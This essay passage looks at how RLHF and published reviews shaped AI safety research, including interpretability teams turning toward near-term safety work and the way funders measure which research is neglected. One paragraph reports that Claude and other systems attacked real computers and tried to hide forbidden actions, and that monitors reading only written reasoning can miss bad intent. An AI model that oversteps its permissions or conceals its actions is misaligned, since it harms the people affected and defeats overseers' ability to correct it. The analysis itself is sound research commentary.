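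Safety work other than RLHF also grew, including evaluations, and RLHF may have increased the demand for them. A model that follows instructions can do more harm than one that only continues a document, so there is more to test. METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, and Apollo Research began in 2023. Both evaluate the kind of assistant that RLHF helped to create.

The companies that used RLHF also built up other teams. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although their corrected total for the three companies is 19. Anthropic's research page *Alignment* (2026) separates the alignment team's work on training from its work on evaluation and oversight. OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026). These talks are weak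 evidence, since they may not lead to a deal.

### A change within interpretability

Priorities can shift within a subject even as the total amount of research on it grows. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think.

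Lindsey gives several reasons. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss a bad intention. Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations, so it is important to know what it has changed inside the model.

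A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Both teams gave up some long-term research to work on present systems, which is the kind of change critics of commercial AI expect. RLHF contributed to this change indirectly at most. It helped make models useful enough to deploy widely, and deployed models produced incidents that needed explaining. Its weaknesses also gave the Anthropic team another reason to study the models' internals, so it created work for interpretability, which is nearly the opposite of crowding it out. The change would have been much the same if companies had trained their assistants with another imperfect method.

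### What reviews could have added

Everything so far concerns the effects of RLHF itself. Reviews changed priorities only if researchers, companies or donors acted differently because of how they presented RLHF. The leading companies had commercial reasons to invest in RLHF and had done so before the surveys of 2023. Neither Strauss and colleagues nor Chalkidis and Søgaard mention reviews among the causes they propose, though they weren't looking for effects of reviews.

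Delaney and colleagues published their list of papers, which covers a period starting 16 months before the first survey of feedback methods for language models. Someone could fairly easily compare the share of human-feedback papers before and after that survey, separating RLHF from debate and amplification. With only 80 papers, the answer would be rough, and a rise could still be due to ChatGPT. But if the share was already as high in 2022, the surveys could hardly have caused the companies' concentration on RLHF.

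Researchers from more than a dozen organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). It appeared in January 2025, and the number of interpretability papers rose more than 2.5-fold that year. There is little evidence that the review caused this rise, or that the surveys of 2023 caused the growth of RLHF, since both subjects were growing before their reviews came out.

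Reviews have a clearer influence on how people measure priorities. To define their categories, Delaney and colleagues consulted earlier research agendas and surveys, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the alignment survey by Ji and colleagues. Strauss and colleagues then reused part of their data. A decision to classify debate under human feedback can carry over from one study to the next and affect which research a donor believes is neglected.

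*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* is partly a literature review, written to help governments and charities decide what to fund. It warns them against duplicating work that companies will do anyway and says that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design may need outside support. A donor who followed that advice would move money away from RLHF.
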